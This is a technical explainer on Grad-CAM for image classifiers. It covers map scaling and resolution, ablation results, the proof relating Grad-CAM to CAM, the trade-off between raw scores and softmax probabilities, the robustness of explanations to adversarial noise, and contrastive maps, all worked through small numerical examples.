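Taking the feature maps after their own ReLU in step 1 makes every activation zero or positive, so the sign of a channel's contribution depends only on its weight. Before the ReLU, an activation can be negative, and a negative activation times a negative weight would count as support for the class. The map would then be bright in places where a feature was missing.

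### Scaling and enlarging

Step 7 scales the map for display. This removes constant factors, such as the $1/Z$ in the channel weights, but also the map's overall strength. In the example, the cat map has a maximum of 2 and the dog map a maximum of 1. After scaling, both have a maximum of 1, and the pictures don't show that the cat score is 6 and the dog score 0. A bright red region therefore doesn't mean a high score. Anyone comparing the strength of two maps has to do so before this step.

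A map can also be zero everywhere if the weighted sum is negative or zero at every position. There is then nothing to scale, so the pseudocode leaves the map blank.

To enlarge the map, Selvaraju and colleagues use bilinear interpolation, which fills the gaps between known values with weighted averages of their neighbours. Enlarging the scaled cat map from 2×2 to 3×3 values, with the corners held fixed, gives

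$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix} \;\longrightarrow\; \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.5 & 0 \\ 0.5 & 0.375 & 0.25 \\ 0 & 0.25 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

The new values add no information about the network. The 0.375 in the centre, for instance, is the average of the four corners. This step produces the soft, rounded blobs typical of Grad-CAM pictures, so their shape does not reflect the outline of anything in the photograph.

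The interpolation method also affects how a map looks. MathWorks offers smooth (bicubic) enlargement, enlargement that repeats each value as a block, and no enlargement. The blocks look cruder, but they make it easier to see how few values the map has.

### Why the map is coarse

The coarse map has the same width and height as the feature maps used to compute it. VGG-16 takes an image of 224×224 pixels and halves its width and height four times before the last convolutional layer, which leaves 14×14 positions. A heatmap of 50,176 pixels is therefore computed from 196 values, whose positions are spaced 16 pixels apart in the image.

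This affects small or thin objects most. In their 2017 preprint, Selvaraju and colleagues used Grad-CAM maps as a starting point for outlining objects and found that the maps missed the bicycles in one picture. They suggest that bicycles are too thin for a 14×14 grid.

An earlier layer would give a finer map, but the maps get worse as the chosen layer gets earlier. In VGG-16, the convolutional layers just before the last halving have 28×28 positions, and those before the previous halving have 56×56. Selvaraju and colleagues computed maps for "tiger cat" at different layers of AlexNet and VGG-16, and the cat became steadily harder to find in maps from earlier layers. They attribute this to the early layers' smaller receptive fields and more local features.

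The way Grad-CAM computes its weights probably adds to the problem. An edge channel is active along the outlines of the cat, the dog and the sofa behind them. Grad-CAM gives this channel one weight for the whole image, so it can't weight the cat's outline differently from the others. If edges on the cat raise the score for "cat" and edges on the dog lower it, the gradients partly cancel when Grad-CAM averages them. One weight per channel works better in late layers, where a channel is more likely to respond to the cat alone.

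Grad-CAM can also work at some layers before the last convolutional one. Selvaraju and colleagues tested it on a 200-layer ResNet, a network built from many similar blocks. The blocks are grouped into sets, and the feature maps shrink from one set to the next. Grad-CAM located the cat and the dog at the last convolutional layer and in the other blocks of the last set, but it failed to locate them in earlier sets, where the feature maps are larger. ResNets with 18 and 50 layers behaved similarly. These results come from looking at example pictures, without any measurement over many images.

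Even near the end of the network, Grad-CAM can be computed at different layers. MathWorks advises users to take the last ReLU layer that still has a spatial grid, or the last layer that gathers the outputs of such layers. By default, however, its function takes the last layer of any kind that has a grid. In VGG-16, that is the final pooling layer, which comes after the last convolution and has only 7×7 positions. Two people can therefore get noticeably different Grad-CAM maps from the same network and image, so a published map should include the name of its layer.

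### Testing the design choices

Selvaraju and colleagues tested several of these choices by changing one at a time and measuring how well the maps located objects. They turned each map into a box as in the CAM experiments, but with a threshold of 15% of the maximum instead of 20%. The table shows the top-1 localization error on the ImageNet validation images. As before, a prediction counts as an error if either the class or the box is wrong.

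| Version of the method | Top-1 localization error (%) |
|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 59.65 |
| Without the final ReLU | 74.98 |
| With absolute values of the gradients | 58.19 |
| With the maximum gradient of each channel instead of the mean | 59.96 |
| With deconvolution's rule for ReLUs in the backward pass | 83.95 |
| With guided backpropagation's rule for ReLUs in the backward pass | 59.14 |

These figures are the same in the preprint and the journal version. Both also report a lower error for Grad-CAM on VGG-16, 56.51%, in their main comparison with other methods. According to the preprint, that comparison used ten crops of each image, while the tests in the table used one.

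Removing the final ReLU raises the error by 15 points. Selvaraju and colleagues attribute this to confusion between several classes in the same image. That can hardly be the whole explanation, because they also point out that most ImageNet images contain only one class. The ReLU's large effect on the boxes is also odd. A negative value can never exceed the threshold of 15% of a positive maximum, so thresholding should keep nearly the same positions with or without the ReLU.

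The scaling step may account for the difference. A program might scale each map so that its lowest value becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1. In the example, the sum for "cat" runs from −0.5 to 2 before the ReLU. Without the ReLU, scaling would move a position with a value of 0, where the network detected nothing relevant, to 0.5/2.5 = 0.2. That position would pass the threshold, and boxes would spread into the background. If so, much of the ReLU's benefit in the test comes from keeping neutral positions at zero.

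Absolute gradients lower the error by about 1.5 points, which looks like an argument for using them. The example shows why it isn't. With absolute values, the channel weights for "dog" change from −0.25 and 0.5 to 0.25 and 0.5, and the dog map becomes

$$0.25A^1 + 0.5A^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

The top-left position was the strongest evidence against "dog" and is now among the brightest parts of the dog map. If the image contains only one object, this may do no harm, and a larger marked area can even make the box fit better. If it contains two, the map highlights both. The preprint also notes that the maps look slightly worse and that a test with mostly one class per image does not fully measure whether a method can tell classes apart.

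Using the maximum gradient instead of the mean makes little difference. Selvaraju and colleagues conclude that it lowers the quality of the maps, perhaps because a maximum is more sensitive to noise, but the difference is only 0.3 points. In the example, the finished maps would be the same. The largest gradients for "cat" are 2 and 0, which give a map of 8 and 4 instead of 2 and 1, and the two are identical after scaling.

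The last two rows of the table show the effect of changing how gradients pass backwards through the ReLUs between the class scores and the chosen layer. Deconvolution's rule raises the error by 24 points, while guided backpropagation's rule gives a slightly lower error than Grad-CAM. Both rules block negative gradients, and they differ only in that deconvolution also sends gradients through units that were switched off in the forward pass. This seems a more likely cause of the large error than the blocking of negative gradients, since those units had no part in the class score for that image. Selvaraju and colleagues instead take the increase as a sign that negative gradients carry important information about the class.

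The journal version reports that using guided backpropagation's rule made the maps less class-discriminative, a drawback the table doesn't show. This fits the idea that negative gradients help to tell classes apart. Grad-CAM therefore uses the ordinary gradient in the backward pass and removes negative values only at the end.

### Guided Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM's coarse map can mark the cat in a photograph, but it can't show why the network chose "tiger cat" over another kind of cat. Guided Grad-CAM adds fine detail from guided backpropagation, a separate backward pass that runs down to the pixels. Guided Grad-CAM enlarges the coarse map to the size of the image and multiplies it by the guided backpropagation result at each pixel.

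If guided backpropagation gives a value of 0.8 to two whiskers, one on the cat and one on the dog, and the cat map has values of 0.9 and 0.05 there, multiplying them gives 0.72 and 0.04. The cat's whisker stays visible and the dog's almost disappears. In the photograph that Selvaraju and colleagues use as their main example, the combined picture for "tiger cat" shows the cat's stripes, pointed ears and eyes, but not the dog. When they replaced guided backpropagation with deconvolution, the results were similar but noisier, with some artefacts.

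In the combined picture, the coarse map determines which region appears, and guided backpropagation supplies the detail that makes the picture look more informative than the heatmap. Nie and colleagues found that guided backpropagation partly redraws the input image, whichever class the user chooses. The cat's stripes will therefore tend to show up wherever the coarse map is bright.

Selvaraju and colleagues treat the visible stripes as important for predicting "tiger cat". They may well be right about this network, but the picture would probably look much the same if the network had relied on the shape of the head. A more direct test would be to paint over the stripes and see whether the "tiger cat" score falls.

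## Grad-CAM and CAM compared

Selvaraju and colleagues call Grad-CAM a "strict generalization" of CAM, meaning that it gives the same map as CAM on every network where CAM works and also works on other networks. It works on other networks because a program can compute gradients in any differentiable network. The proof that the two maps match is short and depends on the form of CAM's final layers.

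### The proof

With $F^k$ for the average of feature map $k$, a CAM network computes

$$F^k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij}, \qquad y^c = \sum_k w_k^c F^k$$

The proof has five steps:

1. The class score is a weighted sum of the averages, so its gradient with respect to $F^k$ is the weight $w_k^c$.
2. Each activation makes up one $Z$th of its map's average, so the gradient of $F^k$ with respect to $A^k_{ij}$ is $1/Z$.
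3. An activation in map $k$ can affect the score only through $F^k$. The chain rule therefore multiplies the two gradients, and the result is the same at every position:

$$\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}} = \frac{w_k^c}{Z}$$

4. Grad-CAM averages these $Z$ equal numbers, so the channel weight is $\alpha_k^c = w_k^c/Z$.
5. The weighted sum of the feature maps is then

$$\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_k w_k^c A^k = \frac{1}{Z}M^c$$

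The Grad-CAM map before its final ReLU is therefore the CAM map divided by the number of positions. A bias in the linear layer doesn't change this, because the gradient of a constant is zero.

The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) derives the same result by differentiating the whole score formula at once, and *Generalizing GradCAM for Embedding Networks* (2024) states it for networks that end in average pooling and one dense layer. The proof assumes that Grad-CAM uses the last convolutional layer and starts from the class score. Further convolutions and ReLUs lie between an earlier layer and the score, so the gradients for one feature map generally differ from position to position.

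The result also holds for networks that apply the linear layer before the pooling, which *Keep CALM and Improve Visual Feature Attribution* (2021) shows is equivalent. Grad-CAM then works on one map per class. The gradient of the score for class $c$ is $1/Z$ at every location in that class's map and 0 in all the other maps, so the weighted sum is again $M^c/Z$.

*End-to-end Feature Alignment* (2026) describes a network designed this way. It reserves a fixed number of its last feature maps for each class and averages all their values to get the class score. The Grad-CAM map for a class is then the unweighted average of its reserved maps, up to a constant factor, and one forward pass produces the maps for all classes. The theorem omits Grad-CAM's final ReLU, which has no effect if the feature maps have no negative values.

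### The missing factor

The published versions of the Grad-CAM paper differ on the factor $1/Z$. The main text of the 2017 preprint gives the relation as $\alpha_k^c = w_k^c$, and a short workshop paper from 2016 also calls the two weights precisely the same. The preprint's appendix, however, derives

$$w_k^c = \sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

so the CAM weight is the sum of the gradients, while the channel weight is their mean. Selvaraju and colleagues note there that the two differ by a constant, which disappears when the program scales the map for display. The journal version moves this derivation into the main text.

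The simpler equation is correct under the convention of Zhou and colleagues, in which pooling is a sum. The gradient for every activation is then $w_k^c$, so the average gradient is too. But the preprint's main text includes $1/Z$ in its formula for the class score, so its equation for the weights is off by that factor.

This factor doesn't matter for a finished heatmap, but it does when comparing unscaled values from networks with grids of different sizes. The same CAM weight gives a Grad-CAM channel weight four times as large on a 7×7 grid as on a 14×14 grid. The factor also makes Grad-CAM's values before the ReLU add up to the class score, whereas CAM's values average to it. Each Grad-CAM value before the ReLU is therefore the share of the score that comes from its position.

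### The example again

In the CAM example, the two feature maps were

$$A^1 = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 2 \\ 2 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

and the weights for "cat" were 2 and −1. There are four positions, so the gradient is 2/4 = 0.5 everywhere in the first map and −1/4 = −0.25 everywhere in the second. The table shows both methods' results.

| | CAM | Grad-CAM |
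|---|---|---|
| Weights of the two feature maps | 2 and −1 | 0.5 and −0.25 |
| Weighted sum | $\begin{pmatrix} 8 & -2 \\ -2 & 4 \end{pmatrix}$ | $\begin{pmatrix} 2 & -0.5 \\ -0.5 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$ |
| After a ReLU | $\begin{pmatrix} 8 & 0 \\ 0 & 4 \end{pmatrix}$ | $\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$ |
| Divided by the maximum | $\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$ | $\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$ |

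The four values of Grad-CAM's weighted sum add up to 2, which is the cat score.

Zhou and colleagues define CAM without a ReLU, so the third row adds a step to their method. In the workshop paper, Selvaraju and colleagues call Grad-CAM a generalization of CAM "other than the ReLU". The difference shows if a program scales CAM's lowest value to 0, because positions with no evidence either way then no longer appear black.

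On a CAM network without biases, the ReLU can leave a map blank only if the class score is zero or negative. A blank map means that every value before the ReLU was zero or negative, and such values can't average to a positive score.

### Why averaging needs its own justification

On a CAM network, the averaging in step 4 makes no difference because the gradients are equal at every position in a feature map. Their maximum, their median or the gradient in the top-left corner would give the same channel weight as their mean, so a method that used any of these would also reproduce CAM's maps. Draelos and Carin (2020) prove in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* that HiResCAM, which multiplies each activation by its own gradient without averaging, also generalizes CAM. Reproducing CAM's maps therefore doesn't establish which of these methods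 is right for a network whose gradients vary from position to position.

In a network with global max pooling, the whole gradient goes to the position with the highest value, as *Object-Extent Pooling for Weakly Supervised Single-Shot Localization* (2017) explains. In the example, the first feature map would have a gradient of 2 at the top left and 0 elsewhere, so the mean is still 0.5. The second map has its maximum at two positions, but the mean is −0.25 whichever of them receives the −1. These channel weights are the same as with average pooling, so the Grad-CAM map is also the same.

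The fully connected network from the previous section used the same feature maps and also had channel weights of 0.5 and −0.25, so all three networks have the same Grad-CAM map for "cat". In that map, the bottom-right position is half as bright as the top-left one. The next table shows how the cat score changes if the activation of 2 at the bottom right of $A^1$ drops to 0.

| Layers after the feature maps | Cat score | Cat score without the bottom-right activation |
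|---|---|---|
| Average pooling and a linear layer | 2 | 1 |
| Max pooling and a linear layer | 6 | 6 |
| One fully connected layer | 6 | 6 |

With average pooling, the score falls by 1, the value that Grad-CAM gives this position before scaling. In the other two networks the score doesn't change, although the heatmap is just as bright there. This mismatch arises because Grad-CAM averages each feature map's gradients, which preserves their total but discards their positions.

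These numbers are invented, so they don't show how often trained networks behave like this. But the example shows that Grad-CAM's agreement with CAM can't serve as evidence for Grad-CAM on a network such as VGG-16.

### Differences in use

| | CAM | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Average pooling and one linear layer after the last feature maps | Any convolutional network with a differentiable path from the feature maps to the output |
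| Retraining | Necessary for VGG-16 and AlexNet, but not for networks that already have the right final layers | Not necessary |
| Classification accuracy | Usually somewhat lower if the network has to be rebuilt | Unchanged |
| Computation | One forward pass for all classes | One forward pass, then a partial backward pass for each class |
| Layer | The last convolutional layer | Any convolutional layer, though early ones give poor maps |
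| Output | Class scores and other numbers that depend linearly on the pooled maps | Any differentiable output, including words in a caption and answers to a question |
| Negative values | Kept | Removed |

The first three rows contain the main argument for Grad-CAM. The argument is strong for VGG-16 and AlexNet, which must be rebuilt before CAM can explain them. It is weaker for networks that already have the final layers CAM needs. Draelos and Carin list ResNets, GoogLeNet and DenseNets among these, and conclude that CAM and Grad-CAM at the last convolutional layer produce identical explanations for them.

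The workshop paper names ResNets among the architectures to which Grad-CAM extends CAM, but at the last convolutional layer of a standard ResNet classifier, Grad-CAM only reproduces CAM's map with extra steps. It adds the option of using an earlier layer or a different kind of output. A programmer can use the overlap to test an implementation of Grad-CAM on a ResNet, by comparing its channel weights with the weights of the final fully connected layer divided by $Z$.

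CAM also takes less computation than Grad-CAM to produce maps for many classes. The rebuilt VGGnet has 1,024 feature maps of 14×14 values. Multiplying them by the final layer's 1,000×1,024 weights gives the maps for all 1,000 ImageNet classes at once, while Grad-CAM would need 1,000 backward passes. For one or two classes, the difference is small.

Zhou and colleagues say that CAM also works for regression, in which a network predicts a quantity instead of a class. Selvaraju and colleagues' description of CAM as a method for image classification only is therefore a little too narrow. CAM can divide any output among positions if that output is a weighted sum of the pooled feature maps. A caption generator doesn't meet this condition, since a language model comes between the feature maps and the words.

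### The comparison on VGG-16

Selvaraju and colleagues compared the two methods on the validation images of the 2015 ImageNet challenge (ILSVRC-15). They ran Grad-CAM on an unmodified VGG-16 and, for CAM, reported the figures Zhou and colleagues had published for the rebuilt VGGnet.

| Error (%) | Grad-CAM, original network | CAM, rebuilt network |
|---|---|---|
| Top-1 localization | 56.51 | 57.20 |
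| Top-5 localization | 46.41 | 45.14 |
| Top-1 classification | 30.38 | 33.40 |
| Top-5 classification | 10.89 | 12.20 |

Grad-CAM's localization error is 0.69 points lower than CAM's at top-1 but 1.27 points higher at top-5. Selvaraju and colleagues emphasize the top-1 result and add that Grad-CAM achieves it without reducing classification accuracy.

However, the localization error includes classification mistakes. The rebuilt network's top-1 classification error is 3.02 percentage points higher, and each extra misclassified image counts as a localization error for CAM, no matter how good its map is.

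The published figures let us separate box quality from classification accuracy. At top-1, the original VGG-16 classifies 69.62% of the images correctly, and both the class and Grad-CAM's box are right for 43.49%. When the class is correct, Grad-CAM's box is right in 43.49/69.62 = 62.5% of cases. The same calculation for CAM gives 42.80/66.60 = 64.3%. At top-5, the results are 60.1% for Grad-CAM and 62.5% for CAM. By this measure, CAM's boxes are slightly better in both tests, and Grad-CAM's lead at top-1 comes from the better classifier.

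This calculation also has a weakness, because the two percentages refer to different sets of images. The images that only the original network classifies correctly may be hard ones, with small or half-hidden objects, and leaving them out would raise CAM's percentage. But they would have to be very hard to change the result. If the rebuilt network had classified another 3.02% of the images correctly, CAM would have matched Grad-CAM at top-1 by getting the box right in only 23% of those extra images.

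The test procedures are another reason for doubt. The two methods' boxes used different thresholds, which may have favoured one of them. Grad-CAM's lead also depends on using ten crops per image, since its single-crop error of 59.65% is higher than CAM's 57.20%. Using ten crops instead of one lowered Grad-CAM's error by about 3 points, more than four times its lead over CAM. Someone who needs a class and a box from an existing VGG-16 can reasonably count the top-1 result in Grad-CAM's favour, but it is weak evidence about which method makes better maps.

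### Other networks and a segmentation test

The journal version adds AlexNet and GoogLeNet to the comparison. Wizwand's *Weakly-supervised Localization on ILSVRC 2015 (val)*, an online table of benchmark results, lists the same errors for both methods on GoogLeNet, 60.09% at top-1 and 49.34% at top-5. The proof gives reason to expect this, since the original GoogLeNet has the final layers that CAM needs. But Zhou and colleagues had already published the same figures, to the second decimal, for CAM on that network, using their own threshold. Two separate runs with different thresholds would be unlikely to agree so closely. Selvaraju and colleagues may have adopted CAM's procedure for this network or reused its result, so the match is a weak independent check.

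The AlexNet comparison is more informative. According to Wizwand, Grad-CAM's localization error on AlexNet is 68.3% at top-1 and 56.6% at top-5. CAM's errors on the rebuilt AlexNet were 67.19% and 52.16%, so its maps led to clearly better boxes even though rebuilding had made the network a much worse classifier. This may be partly because the rebuilt network was trained with average pooling, which rewards detecting the whole object, and partly because a single averaged gradient poorly summarizes what AlexNet's fully connected layers do with a feature map. The figures don't show how much either factor contributed.

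In a segmentation test, however, Grad-CAM did better than CAM. Kolesnikov and Lampert had developed a method that trains a network to outline objects without example outlines. It starts from rough "seeds" that mark where each object probably is, which they took from CAM maps. Selvaraju and colleagues instead took the seeds from Grad-CAM maps of a standard VGG-16. On photographs from the PASCAL VOC 2012 benchmark, the overlap between predicted and true outlines rose from 44.6% to 49.6%.

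Five points is a larger gain than anything in the VGG-16 box test, but the seeds again came from two different networks. The score also measures the output of the segmentation network, whose training includes two further rules, one that expands the seeds to a plausible size and one that fits them to object edges. Seeds that suit these rules can score well without being the better explanation. In one failure shown in the preprint, the final outlines covered two people's faces but missed their clothes. Selvaraju and colleagues suggest that Grad-CAM had marked only the faces because they were the most distinctive parts, a tendency it shares with CAM.

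## What the zeroed classes leave out

A classifier predicts the class with the highest score. If "cat" has a score of 6 and "dog" a score of 0, the network predicts "cat", but raising the dog score to 7 would change the prediction even if the cat score stayed the same. Grad-CAM's one-hot seed selects only the cat score, so the result doesn't explain how that score compares with the others. *Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks* (2020) distinguishes "Why P?" from "Why P, rather than Q?" and lists Grad-CAM among the methods that answer the first question. A softmax probability depends on every class's score, so a backward pass that starts from a probability takes the other classes into account.

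### The gradient of a probability

Differentiating the softmax with respect to the class scores gives

$$\frac{\partial p^c}{\partial y^c} = p^c(1-p^c), \qquad \frac{\partial p^c}{\partial y^d} = -p^c p^d \quad \text{for every other class } d$$

so a higher score for $c$ raises its probability and a higher score for any other class lowers it. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to an activation is

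$$\frac{\partial p^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}} = p^c(1-p^c)\,\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}} - \sum_{d\neq c} p^c p^d\,\frac{\partial y^d}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

The probabilities sum to one, so $1-p^c$ equals the sum of all the other $p^d$. This lets the terms pair up:

$$\frac{\partial p^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}} = p^c \sum_{d\neq c} p^d \left( \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}} - \frac{\partial y^d}{\partial A^k_{ij}} \right)$$

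Let $E^c$ be the ordinary Grad-CAM map for class $c$ before the final ReLU. Averaging the gradients and summing the weighted feature maps are both linear operations, so the same relation holds for the maps:

$$E^c_{\text{prob}} = p^c \sum_{d\neq c} p^d \left( E^c - E^d \right)$$

In *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers*, Cai (2025) proves this for any layer. Some intermediate lines of the proof subtract in the wrong order, but the final formula is correct. The map of a probability is a weighted sum of comparisons with the other classes, and the closest competitors have the most weight. With scores of 5 for "cat", 4 for "dog" and 1 for "car", the comparison with "dog" has a weight of 0.27 and the one with "car" 0.01.

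In the fully connected example, the scores were 6 and 0, and the maps before the ReLU were

$$E^{\text{cat}} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & -0.5 \\ -0.5 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad E^{\text{dog}} = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 1 \\ 1 & -0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

The probabilities are 0.9975 and 0.0025, so the map for the probability of "cat" is

$$0.9975 \cdot 0.0025 \cdot (E^{\text{cat}} - E^{\text{dog}}) \approx 0.0025 \begin{pmatrix} 3 & -1.5 \\ -1.5 & 1.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

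The map for the probability of "dog" is the same with all signs reversed, because there are only two classes. After the ReLU and scaling, both maps are identical to those from the raw scores.

In a real network, using the raw score instead of the probability can change the map. Cai computed maps for "tiger cat" with ResNet-18 on a photograph of a cat and a boxer dog. The map from the raw score marked both animals, while the map from the probability marked only the cat. Subtracting the map for "boxer" removes what the maps for the two classes have in common.

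### When the network is confident

The factor of 0.0025 points to a problem with the probability map. As $p^c$ approaches 1, every other probability approaches 0, and the whole gradient shrinks with them. Cai shows this with a picture of an axolotl, a kind of salamander, that ResNet-18 classifies with a probability above $1 - 10^{-15}$. The raw-score map locates the animal, but the probability map fails to.

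With exact arithmetic, a small factor would do no harm, because scaling the map for display removes it. The problem probably comes from rounding. 32-bit floating-point numbers hold about seven digits, so a program using them stores this probability as exactly 1. It then computes $1-p^c$ as 0, and the axolotl's own gradient adds nothing to the sum.

Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, also tried the logarithm of the probability. In their example, the Grad-CAM maps hardly differed from those for the plain probability, because the gradient of $\ln p^c$ is the gradient of $p^c$ divided by $p^c$, and $p^c$ is constant for a given image. The division helps when the chosen class is very improbable, but not for the axolotl, where $p^c$ is already close to 1.

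Cai's remedy, called ReST, differentiates the sum $y^c + \ln p^c$. Its map is

$$E^c_{\text{ReST}} = E^c + \sum_{d\neq c} p^d \left( E^c - E^d \right)$$

This map highlights the axolotl but not the boxer. But the second term vanishes when the network is confident, leaving only the raw-score map. ReST therefore compares classes only to the extent that the network is unsure between them.

### Changing the map without changing a prediction

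Raw scores have a different weakness. Adding the same amount to every class score leaves the probabilities unchanged, but if that amount varies from image to image, the gradients of the scores change, and Grad-CAM's map changes with them. Oh and Noh's example for CAM did this by raising one feature map's weights equally for all classes.

In the fully connected example, suppose we add 4 times the bottom-left activation of $A^2$ to both scores. That activation is 2, so the scores rise from 6 and 0 to 14 and 8. Their difference is still 6, so the probabilities are still 0.9975 and 0.0025. For every other image, too, both scores change by the same amount, so no test of the network's predictions could reveal the change.

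The gradient of the cat score is now 4 at the bottom left of $A^2$, where it used to be 0:

$$\frac{\partial y^{\text{cat}}}{\partial A^2} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -1 \\ 4 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Its mean is 0.75 instead of −0.25. The channel weight of $A^1$ stays at 0.5, and the map becomes

$$0.5A^1 + 0.75A^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1.5 \\ 1.5 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The two positions that counted against "cat" are now brighter than the bottom-right one, which counted for it. The dog map changes by the same amount, so neither the difference between the two maps nor the map for the probability changes.

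Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, altered a VGG-19 trained on ImageNet. They summed the activations of all channels in the top-left cell of the last pooling layer, multiplied the sum by 10 and added the result to every class score. In the maps computed from raw scores for a soccer ball, a maze and a dog, the highlighted region moved to the top-left corner of the picture, while the maps computed from probabilities stayed the same.

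The size of the effect is convincing, but its location is puzzling. Because Grad-CAM gives each channel a single weight, the added brightness should appear wherever the channels are active, as it does at both positions of $A^2$ above. A spot confined to the corner suggests that either the activations are strong there or the program keeps some of the gradients' spatial information.

Lerma and Lucas suggest that someone with access to a collection of published models could insert such a term to undermine confidence in a network, or that it could appear by accident, since it does not change the training loss. An accident seems unlikely for a term shared by all classes. The derivative of the usual training loss with respect to a class score is $p^d - t^d$, where $t^d$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest. These derivatives sum to zero over the classes, so plain gradient descent leaves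 the average of the classes' final-layer weights at its random starting value, which is normally close to zero.

Sometimes only a few similar classes share a term. For example, any network that recognises bird species probably has channels that raise the scores of many birds at once.

### Which score to explain

Lerma and Lucas make a further argument for probabilities. Training compares the probabilities with the correct answers, and for an image whose correct class is $c$, the gradient of the loss is

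$$-\frac{1}{p^c}\,\frac{\partial p^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

One probability is enough to describe how an activation affects the loss, whereas with raw scores you need those of all classes. If an activation raises every score equally, it doesn't change the prediction, and the gradient of the probability is zero, but the gradient of a raw score can still be large.

Even so, they recommend raw scores for Grad-CAM because of the vanishing gradients. They prefer probabilities for methods that add up gradients over a series of altered images, because some of those gradients are likely to remain usable.

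Raw scores also have an advantage unrelated to rounding. A photograph can contain both a cat and a dog, and a user may want to know where the network finds evidence for each, regardless of how the classes compete. But a user who wants to know why the network answered "tiger cat" instead of "tabby" needs an explanation that includes the competition between those classes.

Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, compared explaining a class's probability with explaining its raw score. They trained networks with a backdoor, a pattern that makes the network output a particular class whenever it appears in an image. A good map for that class should mark the pattern. Grad-CAM and a related method tended to do this better when they explained probabilities. The gap narrowed as the number of classes grew,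 so the choice may matter less for a network with the 1,000 ImageNet classes than for one with ten.

### The image that became an airliner

Grad-CAM can locate an object even when the network gives its class a probability near zero. Selvaraju and colleagues took a photograph of a boxer and a tiger cat and added noise that was too faint for a person to notice but computed to make VGG-16 give a wrong answer. They report that the network then gave "airliner" a probability above 0.9999, while the probability of "boxer" fell from 0.40 to $1.1 \cdot 10^{-20}$ and that of "tiger cat" fell to $6.5 \cdot 10^{-17}$. The Grad-CAM maps for "boxer" and "tiger cat" still located the animals. They take this as evidence that Grad-CAM is robust to such adversarial noise.

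Another possible reading is that the maps explain two scores that had no influence on the answer. The logarithm of a ratio of probabilities equals the difference between the scores, so the score for "airliner" was about 46 higher than the score for "boxer" and 37 higher than the score for "tiger cat". Grad-CAM does not use these differences. Scaling also gives the map for a class that scored 46 lower the same maximum brightness as the map for the top class.

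The toy network shows that a class can have a clear map even when its probability is close to zero. Adding a third class, "airliner", with a constant score of 50 lowers the probability of "cat" from 0.9975 to about $8 \cdot 10^{-20}$, and the network now predicts "airliner" for this image. The raw-score maps for "cat" and "dog" don't change at all. The new class plays no part in computing them, so their stability isn't evidence of robustness.

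The real case is less trivial, because the noise changed the activations and could have ruined the maps. The maps survived, which suggests that the last convolutional layer still responded to the animals in the right places and that the gradients still favoured the channels that detect them. A clear cat map in an image the network labelled "airliner" could alert someone that the label is wrong, but it doesn't explain why the network chose that label.

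The map for "airliner", which the published figure leaves out, would have been more informative about the decision. So would the map for "airliner" minus the map for "tiger cat", which would show where the noise had given "airliner" its advantage. Because the probability of "airliner" is almost 1, the formula above, applied to the probability of "tiger cat", reduces to this difference with the sign reversed.

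The robustness claim also rests on noise designed to change the predicted class, not the map. Lerma and Lucas cite Ghorbani, Abid and Zou, who searched for noise that changes the explanation but not the prediction. Lerma and Lucas think methods like Grad-CAM are good at locating an object of a given class, but that locating it doesn't necessarily explain the network's output. The airliner example is consistent with this view.

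### Counterfactual maps

The negated-gradient map that Selvaraju and colleagues call a counterfactual explanation also leaves out the competing classes, because its seed is −1 for the chosen class and 0 for every other. In the toy example, the counterfactual map for "cat" marks the same two positions as the map for "dog", but it doesn't show that those positions support "dog". It would look the same if they lowered the cat score and raised no other class's score.

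Removing a marked region can make the network less confident, although Selvaraju and colleagues expect it to become more confident. Suppose a patch of water lowers the cat score by 1 and the dog score by 3. Removing the water raises the cat score by 1 and the dog score by 3, so the cat's lead shrinks by 2. Their expectation holds only for the raw score, and only for small changes to the given image.

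The shared term can also make the counterfactual map blank. This happens for "cat" in the altered toy network because all four values of the cat map are positive. Yet deleting the top-right activation of $A^2$ still raises the cat score by 2 and lowers the dog score by 4, as it did before the alteration.

### Comparing classes on purpose

A more direct solution is to put the competitors into the seed. Wang and Wang proposed this in 2022 in a paper called *"Why Not Other Classes?"*. Their weighted contrast subtracts an average of the other classes' maps:

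$$E^c_{\text{contrast}} = E^c - \sum_{d\neq c} \beta_d E^d, \qquad \beta_d = \frac{p^d}{1-p^c}$$

The weights $\beta_d$ are the softmax probabilities of the other classes, computed without class $c$, so they sum to one. If "cat" scores 5, "dog" 4 and "car" 1, we subtract 0.95 times the dog map and 0.05 times the car map from the cat map.

Substituting these weights into the earlier formula shows that the map for a probability is the weighted contrast multiplied by $p^c(1-p^c)$, which is the factor that vanishes. A program can avoid this factor by computing the $\beta_d$ directly from the other classes' scores and starting a single backward pass at the raw scores, with 1 for class $c$ and $-\beta_d$ for each other class.

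In *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025) repeated the experiments with a VGG-16 trained to recognise 200 bird species, keeping only images in which the second most probable species had a probability above 0.1. The ordinary Grad-CAM maps for the top two species looked much alike, while the contrast maps were almost complementary.

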